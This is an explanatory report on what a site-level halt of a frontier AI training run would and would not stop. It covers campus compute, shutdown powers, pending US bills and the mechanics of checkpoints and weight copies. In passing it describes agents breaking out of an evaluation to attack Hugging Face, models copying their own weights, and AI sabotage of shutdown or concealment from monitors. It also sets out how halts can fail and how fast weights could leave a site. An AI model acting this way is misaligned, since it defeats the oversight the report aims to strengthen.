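# What halting a frontier AI training run at one site would and would not stop

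## The stages of a training run and the dangers a halt is meant to stop

A frontier training run is the computation that produces one of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models of its time. It uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for months. Most of those chips are often on a single campus, which is one or more data-center buildings at one location with shared power and fast internal networks. A government, a court or the developer's own board may order a run stopped because it thinks the run has become dangerous. If the order applies to one campus while others keep operating, the result is a site halt.

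A site halt stops further training at that campus, but whether it removes the danger depends on which model poses it. If the worry is about a model that only the completed run could produce, the halt prevents that danger, at least for as long as nobody continues the run elsewhere. If the worry is about a model that the same company has already finished and now sells to customers, the halt may not reduce the danger at all. The common remark that halting one site achieves little is therefore much less fair when the dangerous model is still unfinished.

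### From pretraining to release

A trained model is a file containing a very large set of numbers, called weights. Anyone with the weights and suitable chips can run the model to get answers or actions, which is called inference. Training is the process of finding good values for the weights. Engineers measure it in FLOP, the individual arithmetic operations that chips perform. Nvidia's H100, which the industry uses as a standard unit for computing capacity, performs roughly 10^15 FLOP a second in the number format usual for training, so 100,000 of them at full speed would perform about 2.6 × 10^26 in a month. Real runs achieve a fraction of that because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

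A training run starts with pretraining. The model's weights begin as random numbers. Software feeds the model a passage of text, the model predicts what comes next, and the software shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. This repeats over trillions of words. All the chips work on one shared set of weights and must repeatedly combine their adjustments, so developers want them close together on a fast network.

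Pretraining has traditionally been the largest stage, and it can take months. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, puts it at 90 to 100 days for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that the training time of frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It also estimated that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer who started later would have better chips and methods. How much training a halt prevents therefore depends on when it comes, which could be day 10 of a run or day 200.

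Pretraining might be over by May, when post-training, meaning all later training, begins. Engineers first fine-tune the model on chosen examples of good answers, which takes few chips compared with pretraining. Then comes reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, a grader scores the attempts, and software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Much of the computing in RL goes into producing the attempts, which is inference. Chips that only produce attempts need a fresh copy of the weights now and then, but not the constant exchange of data that requires pretraining to run on one fast network.

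By this point, the developer's own staff may well be using the model for research, coding or testing, unseen by outsiders and on the same kind of hardware that will later serve customers. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has adopted an experimental rule that delays one such use. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before applying it to research on making future models more capable. Such a rule would have little point unless developers otherwise began using new models almost immediately.

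In August the developer releases the model. A single copy needs anything from one server to a few racks, so the company can run many copies in data centers far from the training campus. Some developers instead publish the weights, which anyone with the hardware can then run.

### The campuses

Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they are near each other (less than 10 km apart, as a rule of thumb) and share a hardware owner or operator. The table lists the five largest data centers in its database at the end of November 2026. The power figures, in megawatts (MW), cover only computing hardware; cooling and other overhead add 20 to 50%. Compute is given in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips with the same peak performance.

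| Campus | Hardware owner | Users | Power (MW) | H100-equivalents | GPT-4-sized runs a month (rough) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 90 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 | 50 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 | 60 |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 50 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 50 |

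The last column assumes that the number of possible training runs rises in proportion to a site's computing capacity. It is based on Lee's December 2025 calculation that Fairwater Atlanta could do 23 runs of GPT-4's size every month. Epoch AI estimates that the site had about 370,000 H100-equivalents at the time. Lee expects Fairwater Wisconsin, another Microsoft campus, to manage over 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027. A developer could instead use that capacity for one far larger run, or for a large run and many experiments beside it.

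The ranking at the top of the table is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still ranked New Carlisle first on 6 November, with Colossus 2 at 946 MW, but Epoch expects only about 80% of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The figures also go out of date quickly. In Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, the entry for Abilene rose from 509,000 to 1,019,000 H100-equivalents between 28 October and 1 November, partly because of a revision and partly because of new construction. A halt order based on last quarter's figures could therefore misjudge a campus's capacity by half.

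Each of these large sites holds a modest share of the world's AI compute. Colossus 2 accounts for about 8% of the 15,700 MW of computing power at the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks. That list is incomplete. In September, when it covered 86 sites, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that they held 44% of the world's AI compute.

The large developers spread their work across several sites. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as a user of three Amazon campuses, both Colossus sites, and Lake Mariner, which belongs to the cloud company Fluidstack. It lists OpenAI at several Microsoft campuses and at Oracle's campus in Abilene. The company that owns the chips is often not the one whose model runs on them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. A machine's location also doesn't establish which country its users are in, since *Trends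 in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that customers can reach many of these machines remotely through cloud services. An official who wants to halt "OpenAI's run" or "Anthropic's run" must first find out whose building it is in, and may find other tenants there. Epoch AI cautions that a data center can run many workloads in parallel or divide its capacity among users, so halting everything at Colossus 2 could stop the work of three companies.

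Still, a single campus can hold much of a developer's computing capacity. Epoch AI converted OpenAI's disclosed data-center power into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Abilene alone would be about 60% of that total, though this share is only a rough guide because the two figures may not date from the same month. In *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, a November 2026 interview in Nautilus, the Berkeley philosopher Wesley Holliday says OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its current flagship, at the "Stargate facility in Texas", which is presumably Abilene. Whether a developer could continue an interrupted run at its other campuses depends on the networks and spare capacity there.

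### Four dangers

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) distinguish three powers a government might need: restricting training, restricting post-training and restricting inference. They argue that if dangerous systems already exist, governance has to focus on inference, and measures aimed at training become less relevant. They divide these powers by the type of computing involved, but someone who has to sign a halt order usually starts from a danger they fear, and four such dangers need to be distinguished.

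One danger is a more capable model that does not exist yet. In March, in the example above, the developer's new model is half-trained and can do little that older models cannot, but its test results or scale suggest that the finished version could help people build weapons or could escape human control. Preventing this requires stopping every computation that would complete the model, at this campus and at any other where the developer could continue training. A site halt is a serious tool against this danger because it stops the chips that are training the model.

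Stopping one developer is enough if the danger comes from that developer's poor safeguards, but not if any equally capable model would be dangerous, because rivals would go on training. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, in a passage that appears in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Because stopping one developer leaves these rivals training, Barnett and colleagues give a halt the aim of stopping the advance of capabilities globally.

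A model can also do harm while its developer is training or testing it. In pretraining, it only predicts text and has no means of acting. In reinforcement learning and pre-release tests, engineers give it tools such as a command line, a browser, or perhaps a simulated network to attack. Nautilus mentions the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others, as a case of agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) acting in ways their handlers had not intended. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was running them in a security evaluation at the time. A halt has to stop the training or test process and every agent it has started, including any program an agent has left running on outside machines.

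A site halt can be quickest and most complete against an agent acting during training. Each step the agent takes is inference on particular chips, so stopping those chips stops the steps. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) think officials would most want to cut electrical power when a moderately dangerous system is running on identifiable hardware. They list the difficulty of physically locating the agent among the things that could defeat a shutdown order. That difficulty is smaller for a developer halting its own training run, because it knows where the run is, unless the agent has already escaped the site.

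By August the model is finished, and some customers are using it to write malicious software. Halting the training of its successor would not stop them. That would require stopping inference on the finished model in every data center that runs copies, including inference for the developer's internal use. Withdrawing a model takes different measures from halting a training run. *Anthropic's AI shutdown and the risk to Canada's data centres* (Hogg, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government had an existing Anthropic model switched off within three days. Internal use matters because a developer whose training site is idle can still use a finished model to help design the next one. Barnett and colleagues include uncontrolled automated AI research among the reasons for restricting inference.

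The last danger is theft of the weights or another loss of control over them, such as a model copying its own weights to an outside server. Developers save copies of the weights throughout a run, and a halt leaves those files where they are. Preventing this danger requires cutting off access to every stored copy, which depends more on passwords, network links and locked rooms than on chips. Barnett and colleagues consider it very hard to prevent the use of a powerful model once malicious actors or the public have its weights.

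They add that authorities can prevent this spread by preventing the training in the first place. A halt has some value here because weights from the first weeks of a run are worth much less to a thief than finished ones. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model mainly to gain time to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment (roughly, how reliably the model does what its developers intend). According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), the company also trains sensitive models on isolated clusters to make theft harder.

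One incident can involve several of these dangers. If an agent breaks out of a test and takes its own weights, the incident begins as harm during training and ends with a model at large. An order that would have been enough before the agent took the weights is no longer enough afterward. An order should therefore name the danger it is meant to address, because "stop the run" covers only some of them.

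### Halts, slowdowns, delayed releases and bans

A halt interrupts computing that is under way. OpenAI paused some training runs in August 2026 over cybersecurity concerns, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs*. In public debate, people often confuse halts with three other measures that work differently.

A slowdown lets development continue at a lower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks companies to improve capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up, and he expects that progress "will still seem fast". In his November sequel, he calls halting the technology "infeasible and undesirable", as Lotz reports. Anthropic's postponement was also a slowdown, although headlines called it a pause. The company delayed the start of pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January.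 It did not interrupt a run, and smaller-scale internal research continued, as UA.News notes.

In a delayed release, the developer has finished the model but keeps it from the public. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on techtrenches.dev, relays Amodei's statement that Anthropic held back its model Mythos from February to June 2026. Holding a model back keeps outsiders from misusing it through the company's service, but during the delay the finished weights can still be stolen and staff can still use the model.

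A ban is a standing rule that applies to runs nobody has begun. Signatories of the March 2023 open letter asked for something close to a ban, a stop of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Holliday and his colleague William Fithian, a statistician, want a stop of about ten years. They told Nautilus that manufacturers would stop producing chips that can train frontier models and would make inference-only chips, which run existing models efficiently but are of no practical use for training new ones. The plan would take effect gradually, as the supply of new training chips ran out. A halt at a known building might stop an agent that is attacking someone's network from there tonight, but this plan would not.

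## Who can stop the run, and by what means

Four parties can stop a training run: the developer, the owner of the machines, the electricity supplier, and a government that orders one of the other three to act. The developer can stop the run without stopping other work. The others have less direct control over the program and will usually stop unrelated work too.

### The developer ends the job

Engineers manage a training run as a job, a program that scheduling software starts on thousands of servers at once. An engineer with the right permissions can cancel it with a command, and the chips go idle within seconds or minutes. Other experiments on the campus continue, and customers of the company's released models notice no change. An official who needs a run stopped quickly will therefore want the developer to do it, regardless of who has the legal power to order the stop.

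The people with permission to stop the run work for a company that has spent heavily on it and wants it finished. OpenAI has its own rule on pausing flagged activity, but it can change that rule.

Even a developer that wants to halt its own run can fail to stop it completely. Frontier runs use so many chips that some fail every day, so developers have built software that restarts a broken job from its latest saved copy. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of pretraining on about 16,000 of Meta's H100 chips, only three of which required significant manual work. An engineer who kills a job's processes but leaves the automatic restart on may find the run going again within minutes.

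During reinforcement learning, an engineer might also cancel only the part of the job that adjusts the weights. Agents may then keep running on the machines that generate attempts at tasks, using the last copy of the weights they received. If the concern is what an agent is doing now, those machines have to stop first.

A developer acting in bad faith could cancel the job and submit the same program under another name, and the list of running jobs would appear to show compliance. Hiding the run from the campus's power meter is harder, because a job on 100,000 H100 chips draws more than 100 MW. But the meter only helps if the freed machines have to stay idle. If the developer is allowed to use them for other work, an inspector has to find out what that work is.

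### The owner withdraws the machines

If a company other than the developer owns the hardware, as Oracle does at Abilene, that company can suspend the developer's account, disconnect the servers from the network, or turn them off remotely through the small management computer in each server. These steps take minutes, but deciding to take them may take much longer. Standard cloud terms commonly let a provider suspend a customer whose use threatens security, but the contracts for whole campuses are private, and an owner who stopped a tenant's largest job without a clear right to do so would risk a very large claim for damages. A government order is useful even if the owner is willing to stop the run, because it provides a legal excuse for doing so.

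The owner knows which customer rents which machines, but usually not which program runs on them. To stop a training run, it would therefore have to withdraw a whole block of machines, which would also stop the tenant's smaller experiments and any finished models that serve customers from there. It can do this without affecting the other tenants, which is an advantage over cutting the power on a campus like Colossus 2, with three users.

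Suspending a tenant is not an option where the developer owns the campus, as Meta does at Prometheus and SpaceXAI at Colossus 2. An owner also cannot stop a tenant's runs at other companies' sites, so Amazon has no control over what Anthropic runs at Colossus or Lake Mariner. A suspended tenant might try to return through a subsidiary or a reseller. The owner could easily notice a new customer who wants 100,000 chips at once, but not one who wants a few hundred.

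### The utility cuts the power

Cutting electricity appeals to officials because it seems final. Once someone decides to do it, a utility can almost instantly open the breakers that feed a campus. Everything there then loses grid power, including other tenants' equipment, the cooling, and the monitoring systems that could show what the run had been doing.

Data-center owners, however, design their buildings to survive a power cut. Batteries carry the load for some minutes while generators start. In July 2024, a fault on a transmission line led data centers drawing about 1,500 MW to switch almost at once from the grid to their own backup supply, according to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees grid reliability. Some owners save money by giving training chips less backup than other equipment, since a training job can restart. Others generate much of their own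 power. xAI (now SpaceXAI) relied heavily on gas turbines beside the building when it opened its first Colossus campus in Memphis. At such a site, cutting grid power stops a run only if someone also shuts down the generators, normally the campus owner, who could turn off the servers instead.

Texas Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, lets the state's grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), have data centers disconnected. Inside Climate News reported in *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers* that the law's so-called kill switch lets ERCOT disconnect large users remotely when the grid is under extreme stress. According to Utility Dive, the mandatory scheme covers loads of 75 MW or more and requires shutoff equipment as a condition of connecting to the grid. The Texas Utilities Code, under *Large Load Demand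 Management Service* (2026), provides for this equipment so that utilities can reduce the load "during firm load shed", the emergency measure in which an operator cuts off customers with a normal, uninterrupted supply because the grid would otherwise fail.

The trigger is therefore a shortage of electricity, so the rule would not stop a dangerous model while supply is ample. The rule applies to non-critical loads connected after 31 December 2025, according to the law firm Butler Snow in *Texas legislature adopts new law regarding large load interconnection and operation*. The first buildings at Abilene were running before then, so the rule may not cover the whole campus.

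In another provision of the same law, the Texas Legislature allows ERCOT, once it has used nearly all the reserves it can buy on the market, to have the utility require a large customer to "either deploy the customer's on-site backup generating facilities or curtail load". A data center can comply by switching to its generators, which helps the grid as much as a shutdown would but lets training continue. A separate voluntary programme is too slow for an emergency because it gives customers at least 24 hours' notice, according to Utility Dive.

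Grid operators elsewhere can also shed load in emergencies, under general reliability rules that likewise depend on the condition of the grid. An official who wants to halt a training run by cutting its power would need some other legal authority and would then have to deal with the generators.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The US Department of Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two finished models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026 to create a dedicated shutdown power.

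The sponsor's 13 July draft of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) defines a "covered technology" as an AI system whose developer used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A "covered entity" is a company that operates such a technology, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar channel, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from it in the previous calendar year. The draft exempts purely personal, academic and non-commercial uses.

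Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop inference, end users' access, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down. They would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" to the Secretary of Homeland Security. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
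- concealment by the system of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by getting at its own weights without permission.

If the Secretary determines, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that such an incident has occurred, the Secretary may order proportionate action. The draft also directs the Secretary to consider a graduated scheme, from limiting a model's computing power or disabling one capability, to suspending the model, to shutting it down completely. Services that depend on the model could move to a backup or an earlier version.

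Anadolu Agency points out that none of this would give the government direct access to developers' servers. The "switch" is an order to the company to use its own controls. The company must then confirm that it has done so, and officials verify this by audit, telemetry or inspection. The company must also preserve the model's weights, which investigators need but which anyone who wanted to continue the run would also need.

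A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, but the request for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Ordinary violations could cost up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day. At the higher rate, 25 days of defiance could cost $500 million, the entire revenue of a company that only just meets the revenue test. A much larger company might be able to afford the fines for a while.

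On 26 November 2026 the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wants it passed before this Congress ends on 3 January, after which he would have to reintroduce it. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects him to push for it in the next Congress, but thinks divided government makes the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain.

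### Whether the bill reaches a model in training

If the bill had passed, it might have covered the half-trained model of March, although Broadband Breakfast reads it as covering only systems that companies offer to third parties. The draft defines a covered entity by what it sells, but defines a covered technology by its computing cost alone. A developer that earns $500 million from last year's model is a covered entity, and its unfinished model could be a second covered technology once it has used $100 million of computing. The Secretary would also have had to update both definitions by rule every year, and could have settled the question that way.

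The definition of an incident is a harder obstacle. The Secretary must find that an incident has already occurred, and a model in pretraining cannot cause one. Alarming test results would not count, because the draft excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave under controlled conditions). The yearly rulemaking does not cover this definition. So the bill would give the government no power to halt a run merely because the finished model is likely to be dangerous.

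Whether the bill covers reinforcement learning and pre-release tests is debatable. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from an internal evaluation, and one of the models involved was unreleased. Anadolu Agency concludes that the incident would not necessarily have triggered the bill, although Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to it. The government could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that an agent inside another company's production systems has left that environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and the developer would rely on those words. Adding a sentence that ends the exception as soon as a system leaves its test environment would remove the doubt.

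If the government won that argument, the remedy would probably be adequate. The bill requires a company to be able to stop inference, though not training, and reinforcement learning cannot continue without the inference that produces the model's attempts.

### The case for the bill and Thierer's objections

The sponsors' main point is that no law requires developers of powerful models to maintain a working way to intervene. They want developers to have one before an emergency, and they want a clear legal process for using it. One supporter, Mark Beall, president of the advocacy group AI Policy Network, argues in the sponsors' announcement that developers who can monitor and shut down their agents will ship faster and win customers from those who can't.

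Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, disagrees on almost every count in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. He accepts that companies may sometimes need to shut down their own systems, but thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law quickly enough to deal with a cyber intrusion. He argues that companies might also settle for the legal minimum, a "false baseline of safety", instead of competing to be safer. He adds that American developers would be at a disadvantage because the law would not apply to Chinese ones. He also considers a mandatory switch over an information technology extremely dangerous if a government abuses it.

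He is largely right about speed. With 15 days for reporting and two other departments to consult, a federal order would often arrive after an attack was over. But the developer must keep a shutdown capability regardless of any order, and can use it as soon as its own staff see trouble. His comparison with drones, where years of approvals and paperwork held back American companies, is weak because the bill would not require permission to train or release a model. The worry about a false baseline is a prediction that only experience could test.

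The sponsors give too little weight to the danger of abuse. Under the draft, a company must first appeal to the Secretary who issued the order, and the appeal counts as refused if the Secretary does not answer within five days. The order has no expiry date.

### A power over development itself

A rival bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, deals with several of these problems. Its sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office defines such a risk as a present or impending risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single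 incident of certain kinds.

The summary defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a frontier developer as a company that has trained such a model or "initiated training" of one. The second definition clearly covers unfinished runs. A developer might still claim in a run's first weeks that its model was not yet a frontier model, because 100,000 H100 chips need about 12 days at full speed, and perhaps a month at realistic efficiency, to perform 10^26 operations.

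The order would take effect when the developer received it. A provisional order could come without warning if the risk left no time to give one, but would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would need written findings and would last 90 days, and it could be renewed only with new findings. At a hearing, the Secretary would have to show that the evidence supported the order. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day, half the Kill Switch bill's maximum, but anyone who violated an order willfully could also go to prison for up to ten years. The threat of prison is likely to concern an executive more than a fine on the company would.

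Congress could not simply pass both bills as they stand. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through that Act, unless another law expressly referred to it. The Kill Switch draft does not refer to it. In September the FRONTIER Act was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, as Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

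### Europe's powers and California's vetoed clause

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, a broad category that includes all frontier language models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require its provider to reduce a serious risk. It can also require the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

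The Commission's powers under the EU AI Act apply to the European market. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, so it offers no clear basis for ordering a run in Texas or Indiana to stop. The Commission may learn of the run early, because a provider must notify it within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. It can then warn the developer that the finished model may be barred from the European market. This might influence a company that wants European customers, but the warning would not itself halt the training.

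California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to build in the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" before they began training a covered model. A full shutdown meant stopping the training itself, the model, and all derivatives under the developer's control. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to shut down the machines their customers used for training or running models. The bill did not create an official who could order a shutdown at will, and the requirement did not extend to stolen or openly published copies, because the developer no longer controlled them. Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings.

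### What an order has to name

An order that names only a building leaves the developer free to continue training in another. The FRONTIER Act is a better pattern because its orders must identify the developer and the model, describe the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them, and set a timetable for compliance. An official drafting an order under any law could start from that list and make it more specific.

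The order should define the job as any computation that continues training the model, because a job's name or number is easy to change. It should also cover automatic restarts and, in reinforcement learning, the machines and agents that produce the attempts the model learns from.

A halt order should identify the model broadly enough to cover closely related models. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order normally extends to any model made by altering the original's weights, for example by fine-tuning it or merging it with another, and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. Without such wording, a developer could train the halted model a little further, rename it, and argue that the order covered a different model.

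The order should have a separate clause for copies of the weights. This clause should require the developer to list every saved copy and its location, keep the copies intact, and prevent anyone from loading them onto chips except for an investigation that the order allows. Whether to delete the copies is a separate decision.

Finally, the order should cover the developer's other sites, by name and by a general phrase such as "any computer that the developer or its affiliates own, rent or control". For an Anthropic run at New Carlisle, the names would include the other Amazon campuses, both Colossus sites and Lake Mariner. The general phrase would cover machines that the official doesn't know about or that the company rents later. The owners of the hardware should also receive the order. The FRONTIER Act does not bind outsiders who help a developer continue unless they have "actual notice"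 of the order, so Amazon or SpaceXAI could otherwise keep supplying the machines in good faith.

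## What survives the halt: checkpoints and copies of the weights

Checkpoints, the saved copies from which a broken job restarts, remain after a halt. Developers make them many times a day, so a developer halted on day 60 usually loses only minutes of training. It can lose all 60 days if every copy is at the halted campus and the order keeps the copies there.

### How software makes a checkpoint

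A checkpoint contains the weights and, usually, the optimizer state. In common training software, this state includes two running averages for each weight, one of the recent adjustments computed from the data and one of their squares. The software uses them to change a weight more when its recent adjustments agree and less when they conflict. Someone with only the weights can still continue training, because the software rebuilds the averages during training, but the model may get worse for a while first. The checkpoint also records the step number, the position in the training data and the state of the random-number generators. For reinforcement learning, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also lists a pointer into the store of past attempts and the setting that limits how far the model may drift from its starting version.

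In a typical design, saving works like this:

1. All the chips finish the same training step, so that their parts of the model belong to the same moment.
2. Each chip copies its part from its own memory to the ordinary memory of its server. Training can then continue.
3. In the background, the server writes the part to a local solid-state drive, to the memory of a neighbouring server, or to both.
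4. The servers send their parts to shared storage, which survives the loss of any training machine.
5. The software marks the checkpoint as complete and may delete an older one.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek followed roughly this pattern, but without the neighbouring servers. According to *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), its software typically saved a checkpoint every five minutes, and each write to shared storage took a few seconds. Meta's largest runs use shared storage less often. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides the chips into 10 to 20 groups, each holding the complete weights and optimizer state. If one group fails, it fetches the current state from a healthy one. Only one group needs to write to durable storage, which it does every 100 training steps.

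ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, went further and stopped relying on remote storage for these checkpoints, because storage failures could hang or crash the training. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes keeping them in the memory and drives of the training machines. Each machine's backup goes to a machine outside its working group, since engineers sometimes remove a whole group at once. These backups protect the run if some machines are lost, but not if the whole building is.

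Developers often keep old checkpoints they no longer need. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) describes one system that moves checkpoints from fast drives to cheaper hard disks once engineers have evaluated them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* instead recommends keeping the last three and deleting the rest automatically. With a save every 5 to 10 minutes, as the guide also recommends, the exact version of a model that misbehaved would be deleted within about half an hour if training continued. An official who wants to investigate an incident should have automatic deletion switched off at once.

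Whether a copy exists in another region depends on settings that an outsider can't see. Cloud storage services commonly spread a file over several buildings in one region and copy it to a distant region only if the customer asks. The developer should therefore hand over its storage settings along with its list of files.

### How much work a sudden stop destroys

A power cut erases the memory of the chips and servers almost at once, but the drives keep their contents. At a campus like Meta's, 10 to 20 complete copies of the model's current state would be lost from memory. If the power fails while the servers are writing a checkpoint, that checkpoint is useless and the developer has to return to the previous one. Investigators also lose diagnostic records, which are often kept in server memory, as they are in the tool Meta uses to find faulty machines.

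The amount of lost training depends on how often the developer saves. Saving too often wastes time on writing, and saving too rarely wastes work when something breaks. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) gives the standard compromise, which Young derived in 1974:

best interval = √(2 × write time × mean time between failures)

If training stops every *T* minutes for *w* minutes to write a checkpoint, writing takes up a share *w/T* of the time. On average, a failure comes halfway through an interval and destroys *T/2* minutes of work. With *M* minutes between failures, the share of time lost to them is *T/2M*. A longer interval reduces the first share and increases the second, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, as *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) points out. Setting *w/T* equal to *T/2M* gives Young's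 formula.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days of the training run, or about one every 3.1 hours (186 minutes). If writing a checkpoint takes 2 minutes, the best interval between checkpoints is √(2 × 2 × 186), or about 27 minutes, and an unexpected stop destroys about 14 minutes of work on average.

Newer runs show how much the answer depends on scale. The table assumes a 2-minute checkpoint write in every row. The 32,000-chip row is based on Meta's figure of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, assuming eight chips per server.

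| Source | Chips | Time between failures | Best interval | Average work lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) | 504 | 56.2 hours | 116 min | 58 min |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 16,000 | 3.1 hours | 27 min | 14 min |
| Salpekar and colleagues | 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 25 min | 13 min |
| Salpekar and colleagues | 100,000 | 18 min | 8 min | 4 min |

The last row is the least certain. It has almost nine times as many failures for three times as many chips, and Salpekar and colleagues call the 18 minutes an estimate in one place and production data in another. The row also shows why developers changed their methods. Under those conditions, a run that followed the formula would spend nearly a quarter of its time writing checkpoints and lose nearly another quarter to failures.

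The formula counts only the time the chips spend waiting as write time. If they pause for 10 seconds and the servers finish the write in the background, the best interval for the Llama 3 run falls to about 8 minutes. Meta's grouping of chips allows a longer interval between checkpoints. At about 20 seconds a step, 100 steps take 33 minutes, which is longer than the time between failures, but a failed group can recover using the other groups. A power cut to the whole campus would stop every group, so it would destroy about 17 minutes of work on average.

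A deliberate stop can lose even less work than a failure. In the run with 504 chips, engineers saved a checkpoint every 2.2 hours during one long stage. *From Detection to Recovery* found an average loss of 0.98 hours over 23 aborted runs. Engineers who deliberately stopped the job soon after a save lost only 3 to 6 minutes, while unexpected failures late in the interval between saves lost 2 to 3 hours.

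All these losses are tiny compared with a 90-day run, of which 14 minutes is about one part in 10,000. An official therefore gains almost nothing by choosing a power cut in the hope of destroying progress, and even a minute of battery power may be enough to save a final checkpoint. Training can also restart quickly once the machines are available again. *TrainMover* (Lao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports an average restart time of 6.5 minutes for a job on 8,192 chips, including 1.6 minutes to load the checkpoint from remote storage.

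### How large a copy is and how fast it can leave

Suppose a model has one trillion weights. Developers commonly store each weight in 2 bytes for running the model, which takes 2 terabytes (TB). For training, the software may also keep a more precise 4-byte copy of each weight and the two running averages, at 4 bytes each. A full checkpoint then takes 14 bytes per weight, or 14 TB.

The 14-byte figure assumes particular number formats, and some developers use smaller ones. As a rough check, *FFTrainer* (2025) puts a complete checkpoint of Meta's LLaMA2-70B at more than 500 gigabytes, or over 7 bytes for each of its 70 billion weights. But a model can have more than a trillion weights. Salpekar and colleagues mention one with two trillion, which would double every figure here.

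A link of 400 gigabits per second carries 50 gigabytes per second, so it could move the weights alone in 40 seconds and the full checkpoint in 280 seconds. This assumes that nothing else uses the link and that the storage at both ends is fast enough. Storage at the sending end should be, since Meta's storage for Llama 3 sustained 2 TB per second, 40 times the link's capacity. Over an ordinary business connection of 10 gigabits per second, the weights would take about 27 minutes and the full checkpoint about three hours.

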